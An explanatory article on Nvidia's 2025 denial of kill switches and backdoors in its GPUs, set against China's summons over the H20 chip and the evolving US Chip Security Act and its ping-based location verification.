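# Nvidia's 2025 rejection of kill switches and backdoors in its GPUs

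## What Nvidia said in August 2025

On 5 August 2025 Nvidia, the American company whose processors train and run most large AI systems, published a blog post denying that its chips contain hidden or remote controls. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, by chief security officer David Reber Jr., says that Nvidia's chips have no such features and should not have them. Five days earlier, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), had summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors. Since May, members of the US Congress had been backing bills that would require exported AI chips to verify their location.

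Nvidia issued the post in English and Chinese. Reuters' *Nvidia reiterates its chips have no backdoors, urges US against location verification* (2025) dates both versions to Tuesday 5 August, while Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) dates the Chinese one to Wednesday, probably because of the time difference between California and Beijing.

Reber had spent more than ten years in technology and security leadership for the US government and had then worked at the cloud software company Nutanix, according to Nvidia's short author biography, *David Reber Jr*. CXOTalk's *David Reber, NVIDIA* describes him as a former senior staff officer in the US intelligence community with a background that includes offensive security research. Someone with that history knows what a deliberate weakness looks like to an attacker, but a Chinese regulator who suspects American agencies of tampering with American chips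 has little reason to be reassured by it.

### The chips and the export rules

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, performs many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images for games. The same ability suits the arithmetic of neural networks, so AI companies now install thousands of GPUs in data centres. Most people in this debate call the data-centre versions AI chips.

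The United States bans the sale of its most advanced GPUs to China. Both countries want to lead in AI, and American lawmakers fear what China would do with the hardware. In *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, Tang (2025) quotes John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, who warned that the Chinese Communist Party would use American chips to train AI for its military and for censorship. Nvidia designed the H20, the GPU that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) asked about, to stay within the US limits.

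Export rules of this kind depend on the government knowing where the chips end up. Diversion is the movement of an exported chip to a buyer or country not authorised to receive it. Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that lawmakers worry in particular about intermediaries in Southeast Asia that acquire restricted chips and pass them on to Chinese companies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

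### Five features with overlapping names

Reber's title names three kinds of feature: kill switches, backdoors and spyware. A kill switch is a built-in means by which someone other than the owner can disable a chip remotely. heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* points out that a kill switch could paralyse an entire supercomputer. A backdoor is a deliberate way into a device that bypasses its normal security, usually without the owner's knowledge. Spyware is software or circuitry that reports on users without their knowledge or consent. The wider argument involves at least two more features, location verification and geofencing. Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is in the country to which the government permitted its export. Geofencing makes a device stop or limit its work outside a permitted area.

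People use "kill switch" and "backdoor" loosely, so it helps to ask whether the owner knows about the feature, whether an outsider can trigger it, and whether it stops the chip from working.

| Feature | Secret from the owner? | Can an outsider trigger it? | Does it stop the chip working? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| Backdoor | Usually | Yes | Not in itself, though an intruder might use it to do so |
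| Spyware | Yes, by definition | Sometimes; it may also report unprompted | No |
| Location verification | Not if a published law requires it | Often, by asking the chip for a signed reply | No |
| Geofencing | Not necessarily | Not directly; the chip's position sets it off | Yes, or it limits the work |

The secrecy column is the least clear-cut because secrecy depends on what the manufacturer discloses, not on the circuit. A circuit that responds to queries about a chip's location would be spyware if Nvidia hid it, but location verification if both the law and the manual described it.

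The last column matters more for the bills. A chip that fails a location check keeps computing unless someone has added a mechanism to stop it. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* describes a plan by Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, to track chips and keep them from booting in the wrong hands. The second part of the plan would be geofencing if the chip's own position blocks the boot, or a kill switch if a message from outside does.

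### The post from beginning to end

Reber opens with a list of uses for Nvidia GPUs, including CT and MRI scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars, casino machines and game consoles. He implies that whatever can disable a GPU can disable a hospital scanner. But the list is much broader than the chips in dispute, and casino machines probably contain none of them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* described the proposed US requirement as covering export-controlled AI chips and some high-end consumer GPUs.

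He writes that some "pundits and policymakers" want a law requiring a kill switch or similar control in the hardware, which would let someone shut down a GPU remotely "without user knowledge and consent". He adds that some people suspect such controls already exist. He replies to both groups that Nvidia GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

Reber argues in his first headed section that built-in controls would help hackers and hostile states, damage the world's digital infrastructure, and reduce customers' trust in American technology. He adds, without naming a statute, that the law obliges companies to fix vulnerabilities, not create them. To show how vulnerabilities are usually treated, he cites Spectre and Meltdown, two accidental design flaws in ordinary computer processors that could let a program read data it had no right to see. Governments and industry hurried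 to deal with them. Reber puts deliberate controls in the same category as these flaws because, he says, there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor. He recommends internal testing, independent validation, compliance with security standards, and "defense in depth", meaning several layers of protection, so that no single weakness can compromise or shut down a system.

Reber then compared kill switches and backdoors to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. He said that researchers found basic flaws in the chip, that its access system gave adversaries a central target, and that the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence.

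Reber also responds to people who point out that owners can already locate or wipe their phones remotely. He says those are optional software features that the user controls, whereas a kill switch wired into a chip is a permanent flaw that the user can do nothing about. Nvidia does support software for diagnostics, performance monitoring, bug reporting and patching, as long as the user knows and consents. Reber compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the buyer shouldn't be driving.

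He ends with an appeal to both American parties. He writes that governments have many tools for protecting people and the economy, without naming any, and that deliberately weakening critical infrastructure should never be one of them. He then repeats that Nvidia's chips have no kill switches or backdoors, and adds that they have no spyware.

Reber objects to both secrecy and control by an outsider, without clearly distinguishing them. A secret backdoor is objectionable because nobody told the owner, but the dealer's remote control would be objectionable even if the sales contract described it on the first page. If Congress required a kill switch by public statute, the objection to outside control would still apply, though the objection to secrecy mostly would not.

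### The claim of fact and the claims of principle

Nvidia made two claims when it said that its chips "do not and should not" contain kill switches, backdoors or spyware, and they need different kinds of support. The first is a claim of fact, and someone with enough access to the designs, the finished chips and their firmware (the low-level software that runs them) could at least look for evidence against it. The second is a judgement about policy, which rests on arguments about security and trust.

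Neither claim gives much support to the other. Nvidia could be right that kill switches are dangerous and still have built one, say under secret pressure from a government, or it could have built none and be wrong about the danger. Reber spends nearly the whole post arguing that kill switches are bad policy and offers no evidence that Nvidia's chips don't have them. He recommends independent validation, for instance, but doesn't name anyone who has validated an Nvidia chip. The denial rests on the company's word and the commercial damage that would presumably follow if someone showed it to be false, which are reasons to believe Nvidia but not proof.

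The scope of the denial also changed. At the time of the summons, as Tang reported, a spokesperson had told the Associated Press that Nvidia's chips had no backdoors that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them. That wording more or less specifies what would disprove the claim. Reber's denial is broader, since it includes kill switches and spyware, but it is also vaguer, since he defines neither "backdoor" nor "spyware". He uses the word "spyware" only in the title and the closing lines.

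The title on Nvidia's Chinese blog is a full sentence, roughly "Nvidia chips contain no backdoors, kill switches or monitoring software", and can only be read as a description of the chips. The English title has no verb, so it could also be read as a demand about them. The Chinese title also uses "monitoring software" where the English has "spyware". Monitoring software need not be secret, so on its face the Chinese denial is broader.

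Reber ends by saying that this is not how trustworthy systems are built, "and never will be". Read strictly, this is a remark about trustworthy systems, though it sounds like a promise about every chip Nvidia will ever make. Nvidia was hardly in a position to make that promise, because if Congress made a kill switch a condition of export, the company would have to build one or stop exporting. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, later told the Senate Banking Committee that the US government sets policy and Nvidia's responsibility is to comply fully. Nvidia's plea to Washington therefore qualifies its assurance to Beijing, since a mandate could make the denial false for the next generation of chips. That is one good reason for Nvidia to argue against a mandate.

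### What Reber left out

Reber never mentions China, exports, smuggling or the H20. He names no regulator, lawmaker or bill, including the Chip Security Act, the May 2025 proposal to require location verification for exported advanced chips. He doesn't mention location verification, and he uses the word "tracking" once, in the phrase about air-traffic radar. He comes closest to the subject with "find my phone", which he brings up only because some people propose it as a model for a kill switch. He considers it acceptable because it is optional and the user controls it.

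The post named no addressee, and readers disagreed about its intended audience. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) took it as reassurance for Chinese regulators and the public. A news report excerpted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* described it as "pointedly directed at US lawmakers". HotHardware thought it was meant for both audiences, which seems right, since the post was published in Chinese and argues from America's economic and security interests.

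Journalists also read specific policy requests into Reber's words. Reuters wrote in its headline that Nvidia was urging the United States against location verification, and Tom's Hardware wrote that the company wanted policymakers to abandon hardware-level tracking. These are natural inferences given what Congress was discussing that summer, but Reber made neither request. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) kept closer to his words and reported opposition to switches that could disable exported chips without the user's consent.

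The bills' central requirement concerns where a chip is, and an argument against remote disabling doesn't address that. A supporter could accept everything Reber wrote about kill switches and still vote for location verification. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a group campaigning for the bill, made almost exactly this argument in *The Chip Security Act*. It quoted the title of Nvidia's post, answered "Neither do we", and said that the bill expressly forbids such mechanisms. The report on Slashdot said that the bill left open the possibility of remote kill switches later, and if so, Reber was arguing against a possible next step.

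Reber's objections can be read more generously, as applying to location functions too. He condemns hard-coded controls in general in his first heading, and his complaint about flaws beyond the user's control would fit a location function that the owner couldn't switch off. Any circuit that answers outside queries also gives an attacker something to probe. But Reber doesn't make that case, and some of his wording doesn't fit it. A location function required by a public statute wouldn't be secret, and if it only reported the chip's position, it couldn't disable the chip the way his remote-controlled parking brake would stop a car.

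A buyer of a chip with compulsory location verification would know about the function but could refuse it only by not buying the chip. Reber's phrase "knowledge and consent" doesn't settle whether that counts as consent. Nvidia has since had to take a position, at least for its own software. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States must run its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

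## The pressure from Washington and Beijing before the statement

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Officials were worried that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to the company's securities filing (NVIDIA, 2025), and on 14 April they told the company that the requirement would apply indefinitely. The next day, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld) reported the company's first estimate of the charge. The actual charge for the quarter was $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and purchase commitments that Nvidia no longer had a market for. H20 sales in the same quarter were $4.6 billion (NVIDIA, 2025).

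The licence rule covered chips that Nvidia sold to China openly. Members of Congress were more concerned with the better chips that smugglers were taking there.

### Foster's plan and the two bills

Democratic congressman Bill Foster described his planned bill in an interview for Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), published on 5 May. He wanted to give the Commerce Department six months to write two sets of rules, one for tracking exported chips to confirm that they were where their licences allowed, and one for preventing chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls.

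Foster said the tracking technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips. Independent technical experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. Nvidia declined to comment on the plan, but it had said publicly that it could not track its products after sale. Both claims could be true, because a chip may hold a secret key and be able to sign messages with it, which is most of what a location check needs from the chip, while nobody runs the servers that would query it.

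Foster acknowledged that the boot rule was the harder part technically. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk that the AI safety organisation FAR.AI posted on 31 May, Foster (2025) explained how it might work. Each chip would carry a licence valid for a limited time, perhaps six months. Whenever the chip started, it would check the licence against a timer that the owner couldn't alter, and it would not start if the licence had expired. The owner would have to renew the licence through a body controlled by what Foster called "the trusted democracies of the world". He didn't want any single government, including his own, to hold that power, so he suggested splitting the signing key among, say, six countries and letting any four of them issue a licence.

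The scheme only works if nobody can bypass the chip's secure start-up, and Foster said Nvidia's public documents "sort of go both ways" on whether a debug mode allows such a bypass.

Of what members of Congress were proposing in public, Foster's licence probably came closest to the kill switches Reber attacked in August. An authority could disable a chip within six months by refusing to renew its licence, and the owner could do nothing about it. Nobody would send the chip a command to stop, though. The licence also doesn't match Reber's description, because he wrote of controls that work without the user's knowledge, and the owner would know about the licence from the day of purchase.

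Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate on 8 May. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported on 15 May on the House version, which came from four members of each party. Foster was one of its leaders, but the bills would require only half of his plan, location verification. The other half, the time-limited licence, became, in his words, "a study but not a mandate". The Senate text, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have the Commerce Department examine ways "to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which would presumably include disabling them.

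That month, Nvidia publicly maintained that the bills addressed a problem nobody had demonstrated. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* reported that Jensen Huang told reporters there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling the company's AI chips to China. He told the Senate something very different in December 2026.

### July: the H20 returns and the White House backs location checks

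Late on Monday 14 July, Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again (Fortune, 2025). In its account of Huang's visits to Washington and Beijing that month, Nvidia wrote that the US government had assured the company it would grant the licences. Trump officials described the reversal as part of a trade deal that would secure Chinese rare-earth magnets for the United States.

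Nvidia seems to have expected large sales. DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* (2025), citing Reuters, reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20 chipsets from its manufacturer TSMC because Chinese demand was too strong to meet from stock. In Washington, members of both parties opposed the reversal. The Republican John Moolenaar wrote to the Commerce Secretary to object, and on 28 July a group of senior Democratic senators, including Chuck Schumer, wrote to the Secretary to express their "grave concerns".

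On 23 July the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. The plan recommended that the Commerce Department, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council work with industry to explore using "new and existing location verification features" to ensure that advanced chips were not in countries of concern. Legislators of both parties in both houses applauded the idea, TimesLIVE (2025) reported. The recommendation did not mandate these features or mention disabling chips. But the word "existing" was awkward for Nvidia, because someone in Beijing could easily take it as White House confirmation that American chips already had such features.

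Chinese officials had begun warning about foreign chips before then. On 21 July the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, said on its WeChat account that some foreign-made chips, devices and software might contain backdoors that let manufacturers control them with special signals, for example to turn on a microphone. It suggested Chinese-designed chips for the most sensitive posts. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), a commentary that also translates the main documents, mentions this warning while describing the worry that the Action Plan caused in China, but the ministry posted it two days before the plan came out. The ministry might have had the May bills in mind, or it might have been giving routine security advice.

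### The summons of 31 July

The CAC summoned Nvidia on Thursday 31 July, 17 days after the company announced the H20's return. In a public statement of only a few sentences, the regulator alleged that Nvidia's computing chips had serious security problems. It said that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have "tracking and location" features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature. It required Nvidia to explain the risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20 and to submit supporting material.

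The statement describes no test of an H20 and no specific circuitry, and heise online pointed out that the CAC did not name its experts. English translations also differ on what the experts reportedly revealed. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) quotes a translation in which Nvidia's chips "have" mature tracking and shutdown technologies. The Geopolitechs translation says only that the technologies for such chips are mature, which could mean that Nvidia knew how to build them but had not put them in any product. The first version would be an accusation that the H20 contained a kill switch, while the second would only be a reason to ask whether it did.

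A report by the state broadcaster CGTN, *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025), hints at where the claim came from. It followed the sentence about American experts with Foster's remark from May that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips. Foster may well have been one of the experts the CAC meant, though nothing in its statement confirms this. If he was, the CAC went further than he had. He said tracking was ready, and the experts Reuters consulted agreed, but he said chip makers still had to work out how to build the boot lock.

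The CAC summoned Nvidia under China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws, which let officials summon a company when they find significant risks. Such a summons is not a penalty. Geopolitechs put the likely fines for the company at no more than 500,000 yuan, a trivial sum for Nvidia. The larger danger was a formal cybersecurity review. The CAC opened one into the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and ruled on 21 May that its products had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and many other Chinese firms grew wary of buying them. The CAC had not mentioned a review of Nvidia, but a similar result could have closed off H20 sales to government agencies and state-owned companies.

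Nvidia responded on the day of the summons by emailing the Chinese newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily the same denial of remote access and control that it gave the Associated Press. The denial covered remote shutdown, which is a form of control. It was less clear about tracking, because a chip that only reported its position might not give anyone "access" in the sense Nvidia meant.

### Whom the post addressed

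On 5 August, the day of Reber's post, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who helped design the plan, told Bloomberg Television that there was discussion of "software or physical changes" to chips for better location-tracking. *U.S. explores location trackers for AI chips, official says*, by Lee, Amin and Lun, reported that he had not personally discussed this with Nvidia or its rival AMD. Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) is time-stamped late that evening, UTC.

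The post probably wasn't a reply to Kratsios. The report of his remarks mentions only Nvidia's denial of the week before, and a company would normally need more than a few hours to write, approve and translate a post of that length. Nvidia could have heard him before it published, though, because he was speaking in South Korea, where Tuesday begins 16 hours earlier than in California.

The documents show the post's date, its text in two languages, and what each government had said by then. Any claim about whom Nvidia wanted to persuade is an inference from those facts.

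Reber's post may have been aimed at Chinese buyers and the CAC, the regulator that could frighten them off. He has few posts on Nvidia's Chinese site, but this one appears there under a title that flatly denies the allegation. The CAC was waiting for an explanation, and Nvidia had a large order of H20s to sell. Reber also added kill switches and spyware to Nvidia's first denial, and these roughly match the "remote shutdown" and "tracking" in the CAC's statement. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* presented the post as a rebuttal of the Chinese government.

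Most of the text, though, is an odd way to reassure China. Nvidia had already issued its denial to a Chinese newspaper and could have added a sentence or two to it. Reber instead argued at length against a policy on which Chinese buyers had no vote. He appealed to America's economic and national security interests and asked that hardware integrity be "nonpartisan", which means little in a country without competing parties. His Clipper example might not reassure a Chinese official who already suspected Nvidia of building in a backdoor for the US government.

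The post's arguments suggest that it was written for Congress, but its timing still needs explaining. Nvidia could have made the same case on 5 May, when Reuters asked it about Foster's plan, or when Cotton and the House members introduced their bills. As far as the public record shows, it published nothing comparable for three months, then did so within a week of the summons. However, the Action Plan gave location verification White House support only in late July, and Nvidia might have been responding to that. The timing is decent evidence that the summons prompted the post, but it is not conclusive because the two governments acted so close together.

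The bill in Congress would not mandate kill switches, as Export Compliance Daily noted two days after Reber's statement. A draft revision of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, already had a clause saying that nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Department to require one, although it isn't clear that Nvidia or the public had seen the draft by August. If Reber was addressing Congress, he was responding more to Foster's longer-term plan than to the bill.

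Nvidia probably wrote the post for both Beijing and Washington. The denial and the Chinese edition seem intended to answer the CAC, and the policy argument seems intended to persuade Washington. Reber's line about "pundits and policymakers" and the suspicion that built-in controls already existed seems to connect the two. The CAC had cited American experts and lawmakers, and it was then the most prominent body to voice such a suspicion. The line therefore reads like a description of the CAC's statement that doesn't name the CAC, though the match could be a coincidence.

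### Why Nvidia could not answer one government alone

Any American requirement for controls in exported chips would have given Beijing a good reason to distrust the chips, and the CAC had already cited the proposals as grounds for distrust. Geopolitechs called the American push for location verification the CAC's "key reason" for acting, and predicted that a formal review would remain likely if Washington kept pushing and Nvidia failed to convince the regulator. It is reasonable to infer that the proposals caused the summons, but only the CAC's citation of them is documented.

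The bills could hurt Nvidia in China even if they never passed. To win votes, their supporters had to show that location checks were practical, and the easiest way was to say that the chips could nearly do it already. Foster said so in May, and Moolenaar told Reuters that "the technology to do it already exists". These assurances also made the chips look more suspicious to Chinese regulators.

This also limited how Nvidia could defend itself. If it had told Congress that location checks were easy to add through software and that lawmakers should leave the matter to the company, Beijing would have learned that an update could make chips already in Chinese data centres report their location. Insisting that tracking was impossible would have suited Beijing, but independent experts had already told Reuters otherwise. The claim that deliberate weaknesses endanger everyone was one of the few arguments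 Nvidia could publish in both English and Chinese without one version undermining the other. That may be why Reber chose it and did not address location verification.

The bills did not support the CAC's reasoning about H20s that Nvidia had already shipped, because they concerned chips exported after a future law took effect. The regulator may have had other motives too. The Ministry of State Security was recommending domestic chips, and Geopolitechs reported that Chinese scepticism about the H20 had risen sharply after two members of Trump's cabinet publicly belittled it as a fourth-tier product whose sale would hold back Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that the authorities had been sending companies notices discouraging use of the H20 for the past few weeks. Some of those notices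 may have gone out before Reber published anything. If Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy fewer H20s regardless of what the chips contained, no denial from Nvidia would have satisfied it.

On 14 August Fortune (2025) relayed a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert to China. This didn't contradict Reber's denial, because investigators had hidden the trackers in selected shipments and Nvidia had not built them into its chips. But it made the denial less reassuring, since even a customer who believed him could not be sure that a delivery of Nvidia hardware contained no US tracking device.

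## What the Chip Security Act would require of a chip

The Chip Security Act would require ongoing checks on the advanced AI chips that American companies sell abroad. Its sponsors have rewritten the requirement several times since May 2025. The earliest versions would have made exporters equip every such chip with location verification, and would have allowed the Commerce Secretary to add stronger controls later. Under a June 2026 version, Nvidia might not have to change its chips at all.

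### The bills of May 2025

Cotton's Senate bill is nearly identical to the House bill that Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a week later. Both place duties on the Secretary of Commerce, not directly on Nvidia. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary would have had to require "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" on covered products before anyone exported them, re-exported them from one foreign country to another, or transferred them within a foreign country. The Secretary could have required only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment, which probably ruled out anything that needed a new generation of chips.

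The bills identified covered products by their numbers on the Commerce Department's export control list, mainly 3A090, for advanced chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. The bills may not have covered the H20, the chip that worried the CAC in July, because Nvidia designed it to stay below the limits in 3A090. However, a phrase about "substantially similar" categories might have included it.

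Neither bill defined location verification or gave an example of it. The term "chip security mechanism" was very broad, covering software, firmware, hardware and physical mechanisms.

Holders of export licences would also have had to report to the head of BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, if they obtained credible information that a product was not at the location given in the licence application, that it had gone to a different user, or that someone had tampered with it or tried to fake its location. The Secretary could keep a register of every covered product, with its location and current user, and require licence holders to supply the information.

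### The power to add stronger controls

The May bills would also have required the Secretary to complete a study of further mechanisms within a year. It would have covered ways to prevent tampering, "workload verification methods" (ways of checking what a chip is computing) and ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired products. For each method, the Secretary would have had to analyse the cost, the effect on performance and the potential for new vulnerabilities, the danger Reber wrote about that August. The study would also have estimated what it would cost an adversary to defeat each method at scale.

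The bills required more than the study Foster had described. If the Secretary judged any of the mechanisms appropriate, the Secretary had to require them in exported products within two years of finishing the assessment. The Commerce Department could therefore have made some form of remote disabling compulsory about three years after enactment, without another vote in Congress.

Neither bill mandated a kill switch, but both would have let an official mandate something like one, so Reber's complaint has more substance than supporters of the bill have tended to acknowledge. It is far from certain that an official would have done so. "Modify the functionality" could mean slowing a chip down as well as shutting it off, and the Secretary might have decided against the idea after the required analysis of new vulnerabilities.

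### When the kill-switch clause appeared

Supporters now cite a clause on kill switches in the House draft of 15 July 2025. Under this clause, the Act does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, geofencing or any other mechanism that may hinder a product's capability or functionality, or that undermines its cybersecurity. The draft also excluded any mandate for hardware-based location verification. Neither of the May bills, which were still the versions formally before Congress when Nvidia published its post, contained the clause on kill switches.

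Huizenga then put the clause into a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025). The amendment was time-stamped late on the evening of 29 August and was still unfinished, with a drafter's bracketed question in the text asking what record the companies were supposed to keep. But the drafters had already removed the study of ways to alter diverted chips and the item on workload verification.

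The clause is weaker than the outright ban that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes, because it covers only what the Act *directs* the Secretary to do. The Secretary may still be free to do things the Act does not direct. Huizenga's later amendment, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, has much the same clause, with the same limit. It also lets the Secretary require "enhanced" mechanisms after an assessment, which must consider any method the Secretary thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. A determined Secretary could argue that a disabling mechanism qualifies.

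A court might well reject the argument, since Congress would have named kill switches as an example of what it was not asking for. But the drafters could have written that the Secretary may not require a kill switch, and they didn't. The June amendment also leaves the Commerce Department's existing powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 unchanged, so the clause would not remove any authority the department already has to attach conditions to exports.

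The drafters made one other small change to the clause between August 2025 and June 2026. The earlier text disclaimed mechanisms that "undermine" a product's cybersecurity, while the later one disclaims those that "meaningfully undermine" it. Presumably someone had pointed out that almost any new function adds a little risk. The added word conflicts with Reber's position that no deliberate weakness is acceptable.

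### From any wrong location to "destinations of concern"

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a revised bill on 26 March 2026, according to its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The original bills required location verification in general, and licence holders had to report a product that was not at the place on the application. The committee's text instead required reliable verification of whether someone had illegally diverted a product to a "destination of concern". The June amendment defines that term as any country under a US arms embargo, which includes China, and any other country the Secretary adds. Moving a chip from Singapore to Malaysia without permission would still break the export rules, but the mechanism would no longer have to detect the move.

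The committee's version of the bill made the duty to report stricter in one respect. The original, from May 2025, required a licence holder to report only on credible information that something was wrong. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims any legal experience, quotes the committee's text, which required the Commerce Department's final rule to include a duty to inform BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a product had *not* gone to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. A missing signal from a chip could therefore be enough to require a report.

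Huizenga's June amendment softened these requirements. It says the final rule "may include" the duty to report, where the committee's text had "includes". The committee's text also called for verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June text calls for it only as far as is consistent with recommendations the Secretary will have made to Congress.

| | Bills of May 2025 | Amendment of August 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
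|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Advanced chips and computers, by control-list number | The same, narrowed to products for AI data centres | Data-centre products, without ordinary processors or network switches |
| What the mechanism must do | Implement location verification | Permit location verification | Reliably verify whether a product has gone to a destination of concern |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
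| Reports to BIS | On credible information of diversion or tampering | The same | At the Secretary's choice, when a check fails to confirm that all is well |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Secretary must require those judged appropriate | Secretary must require those identified | Secretary may require them |
| Study of altering diverted chips | Yes | No | No |
| Kill-switch clause | No | Yes | Yes |

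Most of these changes loosen the bill, and several address objections from Reber or the industry. The casino machines and game consoles on Reber's list are now clearly outside the bill. The August text excluded a mandate for "hardware-based" verification, while the June text excludes any mechanism that "requires physical changes to hardware". The newer wording is probably more useful to the Commerce Department, because a check can use a secret key already inside a chip without altering the chip.

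The June amendment would also let the Secretary waive any requirement after consulting three other departments. The Secretary would have to find that the requirement unduly burdens American competitiveness and is inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the Act. Congress would get 30 days' notice.

*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the Senate's version of the defence bill would include the Act. On 4 December, Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it in the final version, which they expected to release within days. The negotiators may have changed the wording again. If they kept the June timetable and the bill becomes law this month, the Commerce Department would report to Congress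 on its preferred mechanisms around July 2027, propose rules around September and have the requirement in force by the end of that year.

### How a ping limits the distance

Every version since the draft of July 2025 has listed "ping-based location verification" as an acceptable mechanism. A ping is a short message that one computer sends to another to see how quickly it answers. The check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light, and it works like this:

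1. A trusted "landmark" server, whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.
4. The verifier halves the elapsed time and multiplies it by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance the chip can be from the server.

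The random number prevents the owner from preparing a reply in advance, and the signature prevents another machine from answering in the chip's place.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip after 5 milliseconds. The signal spent at most 2.5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within 2.5 × 200 = 500 kilometres of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables do not run in straight lines and the routers and the chip used some of the time.

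A cautious verifier would not subtract an allowance for those delays. If the verifier assumed that signing took 1 millisecond but the owner found a way to do it in 0.1 milliseconds, the chip could be about 90 kilometres further away than the verifier calculated. A verifier might also allow for radio links, which carry signals at close to the full speed of light, 300 kilometres per millisecond. At that speed, the same reply shows only that the chip is within 750 kilometres.

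Even a 750-kilometre radius is precise enough to answer the question in the June text. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a signal in fibre takes almost 20 milliseconds to get there and back, so a 5-millisecond reply rules out China. It doesn't show that the chip is in Singapore, because much of Malaysia and part of Indonesia lie inside the circle. The May 2025 bills would have needed a more precise method, because their licence conditions depended on the exact location in the application. A verifier could use several servers and find the area where their circles overlap, but no plausible number of servers would distinguish a warehouse in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia.

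The time limit is much shorter near China's border. Hanoi is roughly 140 kilometres from the nearest part of China, so a server there would need a reply in less than about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out a chip on the Chinese side. Delays from ordinary network equipment and the time a chip takes to sign could easily use up most of that.

### What a ping cannot settle

A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one is only weak evidence of where it is. If the Singapore server waits 60 milliseconds for a reply, the chip could be 6,000 kilometres away, or it could be in the next building behind a congested network or a badly configured firewall. A chip that never replies might be in Shenzhen, switched off, or in a data centre whose owner keeps it off the internet for security. This is presumably why the drafters allowed "reasonable time" to verify or repair a mechanism before anyone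 had to report a failure.

An owner can always delay a reply to make a chip look further away than it is. Making it look closer is much harder and would normally require extracting the chip's secret key. Someone who did that could use a cheap computer in Singapore to sign on the chip's behalf and run the chip itself anywhere. The scheme therefore depends on how well the chip protects its key and on the firmware that controls when the chip may use it. It also depends on the verifier knowing where the landmark server is, because an error in the server's position would cause an error in the chip's.

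A ping also does not show who is using a chip. When a Chinese company rents computing power from a Malaysian data centre, the hardware stays at its licensed location. The May 2025 bills made diversion to another user reportable, but a distance measurement would not have detected it.

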